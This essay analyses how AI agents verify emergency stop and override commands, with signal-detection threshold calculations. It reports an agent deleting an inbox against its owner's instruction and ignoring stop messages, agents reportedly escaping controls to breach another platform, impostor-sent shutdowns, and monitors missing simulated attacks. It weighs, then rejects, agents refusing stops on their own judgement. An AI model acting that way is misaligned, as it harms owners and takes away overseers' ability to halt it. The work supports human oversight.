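# Verifying emergency commands to AI agents from overseers who are panicked, impaired or coerced

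## Two ways to get an emergency command wrong

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, and editing or deleting files. The people responsible for an agent sometimes need to order it urgently to stop, or to do something its safeguards would normally block. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide in advance how much proof of identity it should require for such orders. A strict check may shut out a frightened or injured person in charge, while a loose one will let a stranger give orders. Someone in charge who gives the order under threat will pass almost any check, because they really are who they say they are.

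### The inbox incident

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found that she could not stop her own agent. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through ordinary messaging apps, on a Mac mini. She had asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), she had tried the agent on a small "toy" email list before running it on her whole inbox.

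The real inbox was much bigger, and its contents filled the agent's context window, the text a language model can take into account at one time. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing the earlier text with a shorter version that left out the instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time.

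Yue watched the result on her phone. At 6:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and its code included a note to keep looping until the old mail was gone. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

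It is not entirely clear how much mail Yue lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number of emails in the hundreds, in an AI-generated summary, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. All of this relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) acknowledged the possibility that none of it was real. No later evidence supports that suspicion, and within days OpenClaw's developers changed the software in a way that closely fits her story.

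Two things failed, and they need different fixes. The first was that the agent lost Yue's instruction, which she had put in the chat, where compaction could remove it. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenClaw also keeps a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent told Yue afterwards that it would add her request as a permanent rule. Having such a rule from the outset would have made the deletion less likely, but it would not have given her a way to stop it once it began.

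The other failure was in the stop itself. OpenClaw can stop a run without relying on the model's judgement. The software compares each incoming message with a fixed list of phrases and aborts the run if the whole message matches one of them. PC Gamer reprinted a reply to Yue's post telling her that the word "stop" alone would have worked; she had tried only variations of it. According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), the 24 February version adds "stop openclaw" to the list, accepts trailing punctuation, and treats an exact "do not do that" as a stop. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three stop messages that Yue typed.

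Most likely, none of her messages on the 23rd matched the phrase list, so the software passed each one to the model as further text to consider, and the model carried on. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the effect of such a message depends on a setting. By default, a message that arrives during a run "steers" it, meaning the model takes it into account at its next step. A user can instead choose a mode in which any new message aborts the run, or one in which messages wait in a queue until the run has finished. In the queue mode, a stop order that isn't on the phrase list would reach the model only after the damage was done.

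The incident is good evidence of the harm a failed stop can do, but not evidence about strict identity checks, because none refused Yue at any point. Still, the phrase list worked like a password that she did not know she needed, and she had about three minutes to guess it, in a state she compared to defusing a bomb. The developers then let many more phrases count as stop commands, which is sensible as long as only the right people can send them.

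For a while that condition did not hold. On 2 March, a week after the incident, the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) disclosed that in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.26, unauthorised senders could also trigger the stop phrases and disrupt other people's sessions. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate. In late February, then, the same software could fail to halt for its owner and could halt for a stranger. Version 2026.3.1 checks the sender before every stop, but that check may one day reject an owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which an agent accepted a shutdown order from someone posing as its owner.

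### People, orders and errors

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent is meant to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in this sense. It lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Anthropic's models, and the users of those products. Someone whose interests the model should consider, but whose orders it need not follow, is not a principal.

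An *overseer* is a principal with authority to stop, correct or re-authorise the agent. Most principals have less authority. A passenger can ask an airline's agent to change a seat, but has no authority to shut the agent down for everyone or raise its refund limit. Askell and Carlsmith describe oversight as "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for instance by telling a system to stop an action. They add that supporting oversight does not mean doing whatever an individual user says. The "owner" in Shapira and colleagues' experiments is an overseer in this sense. This person configured the agent, controls the machine it runs on and can revoke its permissions. Their warning about owners applies to overseers generally: "Displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority."

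A *stop command* is an order to halt or pause the agent, or to put it in a *safe state*, the condition in which a halted agent does the least harm. For Yue's agent, the safe state was off. For an agent halfway through moving payments from one ledger to another, it may be better to finish the current payment before halting, since cutting the power could leave money recorded in both ledgers or in neither.

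An *emergency override*, by contrast, is an urgent order that lifts a safeguard or grants the agent more power than usual. Yue would have given one if she had written that her mailbox was about to overflow and told the agent to delete at will without her approval. An engineer also gives one by telling an agent to push a repair to a failing system without the usual second signature. Both kinds of order tend to be given in haste and in similar language, which is a reason for a policy to define them by their effect on the agent's powers rather than by how urgent they sound.

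Identity checks on emergency commands can err in two ways. *False acceptance* is obeying a command from someone who is not the overseer they claim to be. *False rejection* is refusing a command from a genuine overseer because the check failed. Yue did not suffer a false rejection, since there was no check to fail, although the result for her was the same. The flaw in the GitHub advisory does not quite fit the definition of false acceptance either, because the stranger did not have to claim to be anybody.

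For any one method of checking commands, demanding stronger evidence usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Which error is worse depends on what the command would do, so the same level of strictness is unlikely to suit every command.

### What a login check measures

The *Glossary* to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines defines authentication as showing "possession and control" of at least one authenticator, such as a password or security key, that has been tied to the account in question. A successful login shows that somebody controls the authenticator. Whoever checks the login has to infer that this is the right person, and the strength of that inference depends on how hard it is for anyone else to gain control of the authenticator.

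NIST sorts the evidence into three factors:

- Something the person knows, such as a password or a PIN. People can forget it, mistype it, or give it away to a convincing caller.
- Something the person has, typically a phone or a small device that holds a cryptographic key. It works for someone who cannot remember anything, provided that they have it with them. It may also work for whoever picks it up.
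- Something the person is. This covers biometrics: fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, and also habits such as typing speed or the angle at which someone holds a phone. Nobody leaves a fingerprint at home, but sensors misread, attackers can present copies, and a habit of typing may not look the same when the hands are shaking.

Multi-factor authentication requires more than one type of proof of identity, such as a security key that works only after it reads its owner's fingerprint. An impostor must defeat both parts, but the genuine overseer must also supply both, and a bandaged finger or a key left in another jacket is enough to lock them out. That is tolerable for everyday logins, because the person can try again later, but a delayed stop command may come too late.

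### The right person, acting freely, fit to judge

An emergency command raises three separate questions: whether it comes from the right person, whether that person is acting freely, and whether they are fit to judge what they are ordering. A login bears directly on the first but hardly at all on the other two, so treating a successful login as permission to go ahead leaves those largely unchecked.

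A legitimate overseer under great pressure may be uncoerced and right about the facts, yet lack what a login requires. In January 2018, a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile reached phones across Hawaii at 8:07 in the morning. According to NPR's *Why The Delay Correcting False Alert?* (2018), Governor David Ige learned within two minutes that it was a mistake, but did not pass on a correction from his Twitter account until 8:24. He later admitted that he did not know his log-ons and passwords. That does not explain the whole delay, because he was also telephoning officials during that time, and he did not say that fear had made him forget them. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, issued her own correction five minutes before his. Ige later put the login details on his phone, so that he needed to have the phone with him rather than remember them.

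An impaired overseer may pass the identity check and then give an unsound command. Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force posed the classic version of this problem when he asked how a missile crewman could know that an order to turn his launch key was lawful and "comes from a sane president". Slate (2011) takes the view that his question has no good answer. Big Think's *Nuclear War Game Theory* extends it to a president who is "damagingly intoxicated", and reports that Hering lost his career for asking the original question. A code can establish that an order is authentic, but not that the person who gave it was sober. An overseer who is drunk, concussed or delirious and still remembers the code will pass, and a stricter code would not help, because the overseer is not an impostor.

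Having the agent also assess the overseer's fitness looks like a mistake for stop commands. An agent that may ignore a stop because the overseer seems confused could use that as an excuse to ignore any stop it disagrees with, and an overseer trying to halt a malfunctioning agent may well look confused to the agent. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine this kind of oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The objection is much weaker for commands to override a safeguard, because an agent that refuses to lift the safeguard leaves the human check in place.

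The coerced overseer is the hardest of these cases for an identity check because the check correctly identifies her. Suppose that a robber stands behind a finance manager and tells her to have the company's agent lift its limit on transfers. She can supply the PIN, the security key and her fingerprint. She also understands exactly what the order will do and would rather not give it. Obeying a correctly identified overseer who is acting under threat is *coerced acceptance*, which is separate from the other two errors. Adding authentication factors doesn't prevent it as long as the robber can make her supply them all. Extra factors may make things worse if an attacker who can no longer steal or guess the credentials threatens the person who holds them instead.

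The definition of "authentication intent" in NIST's glossary does not mention coercion, though the term sounds as if it would cover it. It means requiring some action, such as pressing a button, to confirm that the claimant intends to log in. NIST describes it as a defence against malware that uses a person's device to log in without their knowledge. The finance manager knows about the login and presses the button, so she satisfies the requirement.

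Real emergencies will mix these conditions. A coerced overseer is probably also terrified and may mistype the PIN, and panic can impair judgement as well as memory. An agent will also struggle to tell the conditions apart from the text of a message. Yue went from a polite question to capital letters in three minutes. If an agent took such agitation as a sign of an impostor, it would have refused a genuine overseer. But treating it as proof of a real emergency would make the agent easy to fool, since anyone can type in capitals.

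## Which emergency commands need proof of identity

How much proof to demand depends on the command, so a policy has to start by listing the commands. Six cover most of what people urgently ask of an agent. *Pausing* suspends the agent but keeps its place in the task. *Stopping* ends the task and puts the agent in its safe state. *Shutting down and erasing* also destroys the agent's working memory, and often its logs. *Resuming* sets a halted agent running again. *Lifting a safeguard* removes a limit, such as a spending cap or a required second signature. *Transferring control* makes someone else the overseer.

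The entries below are judgements about an ordinary office agent with access to mail, files and payments. An agent in a hospital or a power station would need its own table.

| Command | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Can someone undo it? | How fast harm grows | Proof to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work waits | The agent carries on with whatever alarmed the overseer | Yes, apart from missed deadlines | Slowly after a false acceptance, within seconds after a false rejection | Access to the stop channel |
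| Stop | Someone has to restart the task | As for a pause | Mostly, if the agent saved its progress | As for a pause | Access to the stop channel, and more if the order would halt many people's work |
| Shut down and erase | Work and evidence disappear | Data stays on an agent that a plain stop can halt | Not without a backup | At once after a false acceptance, slowly after a false rejection | Strong |
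| Resume | The fault or the attack starts up again | Downtime continues | Another stop ends it, but does not reverse what the agent did in between | Within seconds after a false acceptance, slowly after a false rejection | Strong, but quick to give |
| Lift a safeguard | A stranger can spend, delete or disclose what the safeguard protected | Urgent work waits, or a person does it by hand | The safeguard can come back, but the money or data may not | Within seconds after a false acceptance, usually over minutes or hours after a false rejection | Strong |
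| Transfer control | The impostor becomes the overseer and passes every later check | The old overseer, who may be unreachable, stays in charge | Only if someone else can still revoke the transfer | At once after a false acceptance, slowly after a false rejection if a deputy exists | Strongest |

An order to shut down and erase data needs much more proof of identity than an order to stop. Erasure is permanent, and someone who has misused an agent has a good reason to want its logs gone. A policy can split the order in two, so that the agent stops at once but keeps its data until the sender proves who they are. The delay does little harm because the agent has already stopped.

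These consequences show which commands should have a low threshold, but the exact threshold also depends on how often impostors try.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A stop command should need little proof of identity because obeying the wrong person usually does little harm. A stranger who halts an agent gains no other power over it, and a real overseer can restart it. Refusing a real overseer can do more harm because the agent keeps running, and Yue's agent was deleting mail faster than she could type. An emergency override should need more proof because wrongly obeying one gives a stranger the power that the safeguard was meant to withhold. If the agent wrongly refuses an override, it keeps its existing powers, and a person can often do the urgent job by hand.

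A command to resume needs proof of identity, even if it seems harmless because it only restores normal operation. A stop gives little protection if anyone can cancel it, and the person most eager to cancel it may be the one who caused the emergency.

Emergency stops on factory machinery are already designed to work without proof of identity. The International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, requires that "a single human action" start the stop. It also requires the stop function to be available and operational at all times, and to override every other function in every operating mode. A login screen would break the first rule, and a stop that depended on a login server would break the second whenever the server failed.

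The rules on restarting are much stricter. ISO requires the stop to stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may work on the stopped operations. The reset must not start the machine, so restarting takes two separate acts. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of an older edition, adds that a reset was possible only at the place where someone had triggered the stop. This presumably made people more likely to look at the machine before restarting it.

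For an AI agent, the equivalent is a switch in the software outside the model. Once someone stops the agent, the switch blocks its access to tools, and no later chat message can restore that access. A verified overseer resets the switch and then separately tells the agent to continue.

The comparison is imperfect because a person who hits a red button without an identity check has already got past the factory gate and the other workers. An agent that takes orders through a messaging app has no such barriers, which is how strangers could halt other people's OpenClaw sessions. "Little proof" should therefore mean access to a channel that outsiders cannot reach, such as a company's own chat system or a phone that the overseer has already paired with the agent. This adds no work for a frightened overseer during the emergency, because she set up the access beforehand.

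An agent that reads the word "stop" in an email or on a web page should not halt because of it. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to treat instructions inside such material as information, not as commands it must follow.

Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude has a similar asymmetry, asking for more caution towards instructions that unlock behaviour than towards instructions that make Claude more conservative. In their example, a business allows Claude to curse, and then a message in the user's turn, supposedly from the business, tells it not to. They say Claude can simply comply, because it would have stopped cursing if the user had asked. Claude therefore doesn't need to check who sent the message.

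An agent can obey many stop commands without proof of identity, but only when the sender could have given the order in their own name. An airline passenger, for example, can end her own chat with the airline's agent without proving who she is. If she signs a message as the airline's head of operations and orders the agent to stop serving everyone, the agent needs proof of her identity.

### When stopping does the damage

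All of this assumes that a halted agent does less harm than a running one. ISO's standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and some agents would qualify for that exemption, at least in part.

An agent might watch the bedside monitors on a hospital ward overnight and call a nurse when a patient's oxygen drops. If an intruder tells it to switch off and it obeys, the nurses see no sign of this and believe it is still watching. A patient could die as a result, so the argument for requiring little proof of identity fails if "stop" means "switch off".

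A stop could remove the agent's power to change anything, but leave a simple alarm running and notify the nurses that they must now watch the monitors themselves. Similarly, ISO requires that a machine's emergency stop not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Some equipment may also have to keep running, including the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece in place.

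Silencing the ward's alarm as well would remove a safeguard, whatever the sender calls it, and should require the same proof as any other override. The same applies to stopping an agent that screens payments for fraud, since a thief could benefit from that. Commands that reduce what can happen unchecked should require little proof, and these include most but not all stop commands.

Stopping a half-finished migration raises a different problem, timing. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database and has moved 600,000 when it receives a stop command. Cutting it off mid-write risks leaving the data inconsistent, just as cutting off a payment between two ledgers does. Machinery has two kinds of stop for this reason, as iTeh Standards describes. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to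 a controlled halt.

For an agent, a controlled halt means finishing the current batch and then losing access. The time limit has to be fixed in advance and enforced by software outside the model, because otherwise the agent could take hours to finish. If a batch of 1,000 records takes two seconds, the overseer waits at most two seconds.

If the agent is writing corrupt records, finishing the batch is the wrong choice because it can add up to a thousand more. But asking a panicking overseer to choose between two kinds of stop seems worse. ISO requires that nobody should have to consider the effects before deciding to press the button. The designer must therefore choose the kind of stop for each task beforehand, and small batches limit the damage from a wrong choice.

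The agent is responsible for some of the preparation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, asks a model to plan for an abrupt shutdown before it takes irreversible steps. For example, it suggests backing up the current state, trying the procedure in a dry run, and recording what the model has done and how to reverse it. Stopping an agent that does these things is less harmful, so its overseers can be less strict about who stops it.

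The hardest objection to answer is that a low threshold of proof for stop commands allows repeated false stops. A rival or a resentful employee who can halt an agent every ten minutes can make it useless without taking it over.

The proof required for a stop command can depend on how much the command halts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets a customer halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A policy could let anyone in a session halt that session, but require a verified overseer to halt the whole account. If only one person is authorised to do that, a fault may spread to hundreds of agents before she finds her security key. Several people should therefore be able to order the account-wide stop, with whichever of their credentials is quickest to use.

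The other defence is to let a verified overseer restart the agent quickly. If a saboteur triggers ten false stops a day, the agent loses twenty minutes when each restart takes two minutes, but ten hours when each takes an hour. Restarting should still require strong proof of identity, but the proof can be quick to give. More than one person should be able to give it, so that a saboteur cannot keep the agent stopped by waiting until the only overseer is asleep.

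If an agent receives false stop commands, its operator can block the account that sent them or close the gap it used, which keeps the stop easy for everyone else to use. Demanding stronger proof from everyone is tempting but would be a mistake. An attacker could send harmless false stops until the operator raises the standard of proof, then begin the real attack when a frightened overseer can no longer meet it.

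### Refusing a stop from someone who seems drunk

Even with good safe states, some stops will be bad decisions by an authorized person. For example, an on-call engineer might come home drunk, misread an alert, and halt an agent that is restoring a hospital's booking system. Most workplaces would keep him away from the controls that night. It seems odd to build an agent that can tell from his messages that he is drunk but must ignore it.

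There is a reasonable case for letting the agent refuse such a stop. Stopping may do serious harm, and the agent may be the only party awake with a full view of the task. Askell and Carlsmith point out that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. They also concede that a model with good enough values would lose a little by always deferring to humans. That loss will probably grow as models improve, because more of the stops they disagree with will be mistakes.

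But the case against refusal is much stronger. Panic is poor evidence against an overseer because a real emergency also causes it, as Yue's messages showed. An emergency does not make an overseer drunk, but a drunk overseer can still be right that the agent is deleting the wrong files.

The agent is also badly placed to judge whether a stop command is confused. People most need to stop an agent when it has misunderstood its task, and that misunderstanding will make a correct command look like a confused one. Yue's agent had lost the instruction to wait, so from its remaining context it appeared to be doing what she wanted.

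Askell and Carlsmith make a more general argument by comparing models that have good or bad values and that accept or reject oversight. A model with good values loses very little by accepting correction, and a model with bad values that accepts correction can be stopped before a disaster. If a model rejects correction, its makers are lucky if its values are good, and the result could be catastrophic if they are bad. Since nobody can yet verify a model's values, accepting correction is the better policy. This argument concerns a model's whole disposition and does not show that every stop is wise, but it strengthens the worry that a model would use an overseer's apparent confusion as an excuse.

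An exception would also make refusals harder to interpret. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude’s new constitution* objects that once a model has complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning sign. If agents may never refuse a stop command, any refusal is a malfunction and people know how to respond. With an exception for drunk overseers, the agent would keep running while someone investigated whether the overseer had been drinking.

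Attackers could exploit the exception too. Someone who wants an agent to keep running would only have to persuade it that the overseer is impaired, perhaps by telling it that she has been drinking and that it should ignore her until morning.

On balance, an agent should not refuse an order to stop because the overseer seems panicked, impaired or coerced. It can stop first, then object, explain what it left unfinished and alert a second overseer, who can resume the work if the stop was a mistake. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to disagree strongly through legitimate channels, provided that it does not lie, sabotage or try to escape to get its way. The overseer's condition can count for more when the order is to erase, resume, lift a safeguard or transfer control, because waiting for a sober colleague is usually safer in those cases.

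### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's rules depend on whether the person giving the order is legitimate, not whether they are competent. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to use illegitimate means to prevent an "appropriate principal" from stopping an action or pausing the model entirely. This no longer applies if the chain of authority is compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the model or a group inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official processes. Claude need not support these people's attempts at control, because they are not legitimate principals.

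So Claude has to decide who is appropriate, often with little evidence. Askell and Carlsmith want it to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. An urgent message "from Anthropic" that lifts a restriction should therefore get no more trust than its channel justifies. A message that asks Claude to halt can often succeed even with little trust, for the reason given in the cursing example.

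OpenAI relies more on formal rank. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec lists evading shutdown among the goals a model must not adopt. It also requires every agreed scope of work to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents the model hands work to must also obey stop-work requests.

The timer deserves more attention because it limits the harm from a false rejection. Even if an overseer has lost every credential, the agent still stops when the time runs out. With a 30-minute timer, she waits at most 30 minutes, which would have been far too long for Yue but is much better than waiting for a locksmith.

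For overrides, OpenAI asks models to stay within the agreed scope unless the original user or developer approves a change, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. A warning in a lower-ranking message that thousands of people will die must not change how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security updates on a company wiki, but the page says to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before doing any of this. Asking protects a user who has not read the page, but it does not stop an impostor who has taken over the user's account, because the impostor will confirm.

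This approach ranks each message by a label, such as "developer" or "user", that the surrounding application attaches. The ranking is therefore only as reliable as the application's identity check, and the application may not have made one. Between messages of equal rank, the later one wins. That suits ordinary work, but "carry on" from a user's account can cancel a "stop" sent from the same account a minute earlier. Anyone who wants a stop to hold until an authorised reset, as on a factory machine, has to build that into the software around the model.

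OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people may disagree with the result in a particular case, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Microsoft AI has announced a similar but broader aim. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that its head, Mustafa Suleyman, has set up a team to build systems that are subordinate and controllable. That aim is too general to settle whose stop command a system should obey, or on what evidence.

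### The 30-minute default

OpenAI has also changed what its own staff do when they are unsure whether to stop something. In July 2026, its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff had investigated a security alert on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

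Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new procedure in which monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The staff who receive the alert then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once, even without proof that the danger is real.

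The rule applies to staff inside OpenAI, whose identity is known, but the same default would suit stop commands from unverified senders. An agent, or the software around it, could pause first and check who sent the order afterwards. OpenAI already expects to interrupt some legitimate work. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the safeguards accompanying the Astra model can slow, pause or stop harmless tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

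But thirty minutes is too long for many agents. The two stages together could take an hour from detection to pause, and Yue needed her agent to stop within about three minutes. Axios quotes OpenAI's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a human decision.

Automatic shutdown would still depend on a monitor noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. When monitoring misses an attack, the first warning may come from a person who has noticed something odd and wants the agent to stop before she can explain why.

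## Setting the threshold from error rates and costs

How strict a check should be depends on how well it separates genuine overseers from impostors, how many requests come from impostors, and how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory combines these into a single threshold. It confirms that stop commands need very little proof. The result for emergency overrides is worrying, because even the best threshold can reject most of the frightened overseers who try to give one.

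### Match scores and error curves

A fingerprint or face reader produces a *match score*, which measures how closely a new sample resembles the one on file. A finger never gives exactly the same reading twice, and some strangers' fingers look similar, so the scores of genuine users and impostors overlap. The system accepts any sample that scores above the threshold.

Suppose impostors' scores form a bell curve centred on 0 and genuine overseers' scores form an equally wide one centred on 3, measured in standard deviations. The distance between the centres, *d*, measures how well the check separates the two groups. With the threshold at 1, the system accepts 98% of genuine overseers and 16% of impostors. Raising it to 2 cuts these rates to 84% and 2%, and raising it to 3 cuts them to 50% and 0.1%.

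The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold changes. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. In their mammography example, a more lenient threshold raises the number of cancers found from 80 to 95 of every 100, but also raises false alarms from 20 to 50 for every 100 women without cancer. Finding more cancers without more false alarms requires a better test, which has a higher curve.

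People who test biometric systems often use a *detection error trade-off* (DET) plot, which shows false rejections against false acceptances and stretches both axes near zero. The stretching makes the gap between one error in 1,000 and one in 10,000 easy to see, when it would be almost invisible on an ROC curve. If the scores are bell-shaped, it also turns the curve into a straight line. Neither plot shows which threshold produces which point, so an operator choosing a setting should also ask for a graph of each error rate against the threshold. ISO's biometric testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021), covers this type of graph.

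Vendors and researchers often summarise the whole curve with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. In the example above it is 6.7%, at a threshold of 1.5. With a *d* of 2 it would be 16%. The equal error rate is useful for comparing products, and it can also serve as an upper bound on the overall error rate. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) prove in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* that this bound holds for any proportion of impostors if a system's scores are well calibrated and its threshold is set to minimise errors.

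Setting the threshold where the two error rates are equal makes sense only if the two errors do about the same total harm, which is rarely true for emergency commands. *t-DCF* (2018), a paper on testing voice checks against faked speech, gives the example of a bank that may lose far more by admitting an intruder than by turning away a customer.

### What current standards require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) require that a biometric system match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons for every demographic group, and recommend that it fail to match the right person less than 5% of the time. The previous limit on false matches was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest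 NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new version.

A system that only just met both figures would have a *d* of about 5.4. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* sets out the conversion, which expresses the true and false acceptance rates as positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. A *d* of 5.4 is far better than the 3 in the example, but it applies to impostors who present their own face or finger. NIST warns that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. For attackers who present a copy, such as a photograph or a mould of a fingerprint, it recommends only that tests show fewer than 7% getting through, a ceiling 700 times the limit on false matches. If the system still fails to match 5% of genuine users, its *d* against these attackers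 is only about 3.1.

NIST explains that designers usually favour a low false match rate because a genuine user who is rejected can often try again or use another method. An overseer who urgently needs to stop an agent may not have time for either.

The guidelines require a fixed threshold for the biometric system, so an operator who follows them cannot set a looser face-match threshold for stop commands than for overrides. She has to vary which credentials each command requires instead, for example by accepting a stop command from a paired phone without a face check. The calculation below still helps because it shows how much total evidence each command needs.

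NIST requires biometric systems to pass performance tests under ISO/IEC 19795-1, which ISO marked for revision in September 2025. The standard covers how to measure and report error rates, but not how to choose the right trade-off between them. *t-EER* (2023) points out that the operator of a working system must set that trade-off in advance, based on knowledge of the environment.

### Deriving the threshold

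Suppose a request arrives with score *s*. If the agent accepts it, the expected cost is the cost of a false acceptance multiplied by the probability that the sender is an impostor. If the agent refuses, the expected cost is the cost of a false rejection multiplied by the probability that the sender is genuine. The agent should accept when accepting is cheaper:

cost of false rejection × P(genuine, given *s*) > cost of false acceptance × P(impostor, given *s*)

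By Bayes' rule, each of these probabilities is proportional to the share of requests that come from that kind of sender, multiplied by how often such senders produce the score *s*. Substituting and rearranging gives:

P(*s*, given genuine) / P(*s*, given impostor) > B

B = (cost of false acceptance × share of impostors) / (cost of false rejection × share of genuine requests)

The left-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the score favours a genuine sender. B is the minimum ratio the agent should accept. If B is 11, a score must be at least 11 times as common among genuine overseers as among impostors.

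Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which the one above sets to zero. An operator doesn't need to assign a number to every outcome, because only the ratio of the costs matters. It is enough to estimate, for example, that a wrongful override would be about a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

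For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at score *s* is e raised to the power (*ds* − *d*²/2). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the threshold:

accept when *s* > *d*/2 + ln(B)/*d*

The term *d*/2 is the midpoint between the two curves, where the equal error rate lies. The other term shifts the threshold from there to account for the costs and the share of impostors. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same shift and notes that it becomes extreme when *d* is very small. The score then gives little evidence about who is asking, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the operator believed beforehand.

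A code or password is either right or wrong, with no sliding score, so there are only two likelihood ratios to calculate. Suppose a frightened overseer enters her code correctly 70% of the time and 1% of impostors have stolen it. A correct code then has a likelihood ratio of 70, and a wrong one about 0.3 (30% divided by 99%). A correct code would pass if B were 11 but fail if B were 100. If B were 0.001, even a wrong code would pass, so there would be no point in asking for one.

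### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One request in ten comes from an impostor. For an emergency override, obeying an impostor is 100 times as bad as refusing a genuine overseer, so B is (100 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.9), or about 11. For a stop command, refusing a genuine overseer is 100 times as bad as obeying an impostor, so B is about 0.001. The overseer's *d* is 3 when she is calm and 2 when she is stressed, assuming that stress makes her scores harder to tell from an impostor's.

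In the table, the less harmful error for each command counts as one unit of harm. The last column gives the harm from the best policy that uses no check.

| Command | Overseer | Best threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine requests refused | Cost per 1,000 requests | Cost with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Calm | 2.3 | 1.1% | 24% | 325 | 900 (refuse everyone) |
| Override | Stressed | 2.2 | 1.4% | 58% | 660 | 900 (refuse everyone) |
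| Stop | Calm | −0.8 | 78% | 0.008% | 85 | 100 (accept everyone) |
| Stop | Stressed | −2.4 | 99% | 0.0005% | 99.7 | 100 (accept everyone) |

For a stop command from a stressed overseer, the best threshold accepts 99% of impostors and saves only about a third of a unit compared with accepting everyone. Any delay or confusion the check caused would probably outweigh that saving. This supports accepting stop commands from anyone with access to a private channel, without further proof.

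Setting the threshold at the equal error rate for the same stop command would refuse 16% of genuine stops, or 143 out of every 900, and raise the cost from 100 units to about 14,300. For a calm overseer's override, the same choice would more than double the cost, from 325 to 728.

The override results are more worrying. Refusing a quarter of calm overseers is a nuisance, but refusing 58% of stressed overseers fails the people the policy exists for. The problem is the drop in *d*, and adjusting the threshold does little to offset it. If the operator left the threshold at the calm setting, the check would refuse 62% of stressed overseers, so adjusting it for stress helps only four in every hundred.

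Published benchmarks are a poor guide here because they assume their own error costs and their own share of genuine attempts. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) quotes the weights for NIST's 2019 speaker recognition evaluation, which weight the two errors equally and assume that only 5% of attempts are genuine, giving a B of 19. A system that ranks first on that measure could still be a bad choice for stop commands, where B is about 17,000 times smaller.

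### Urgency as evidence about the sender

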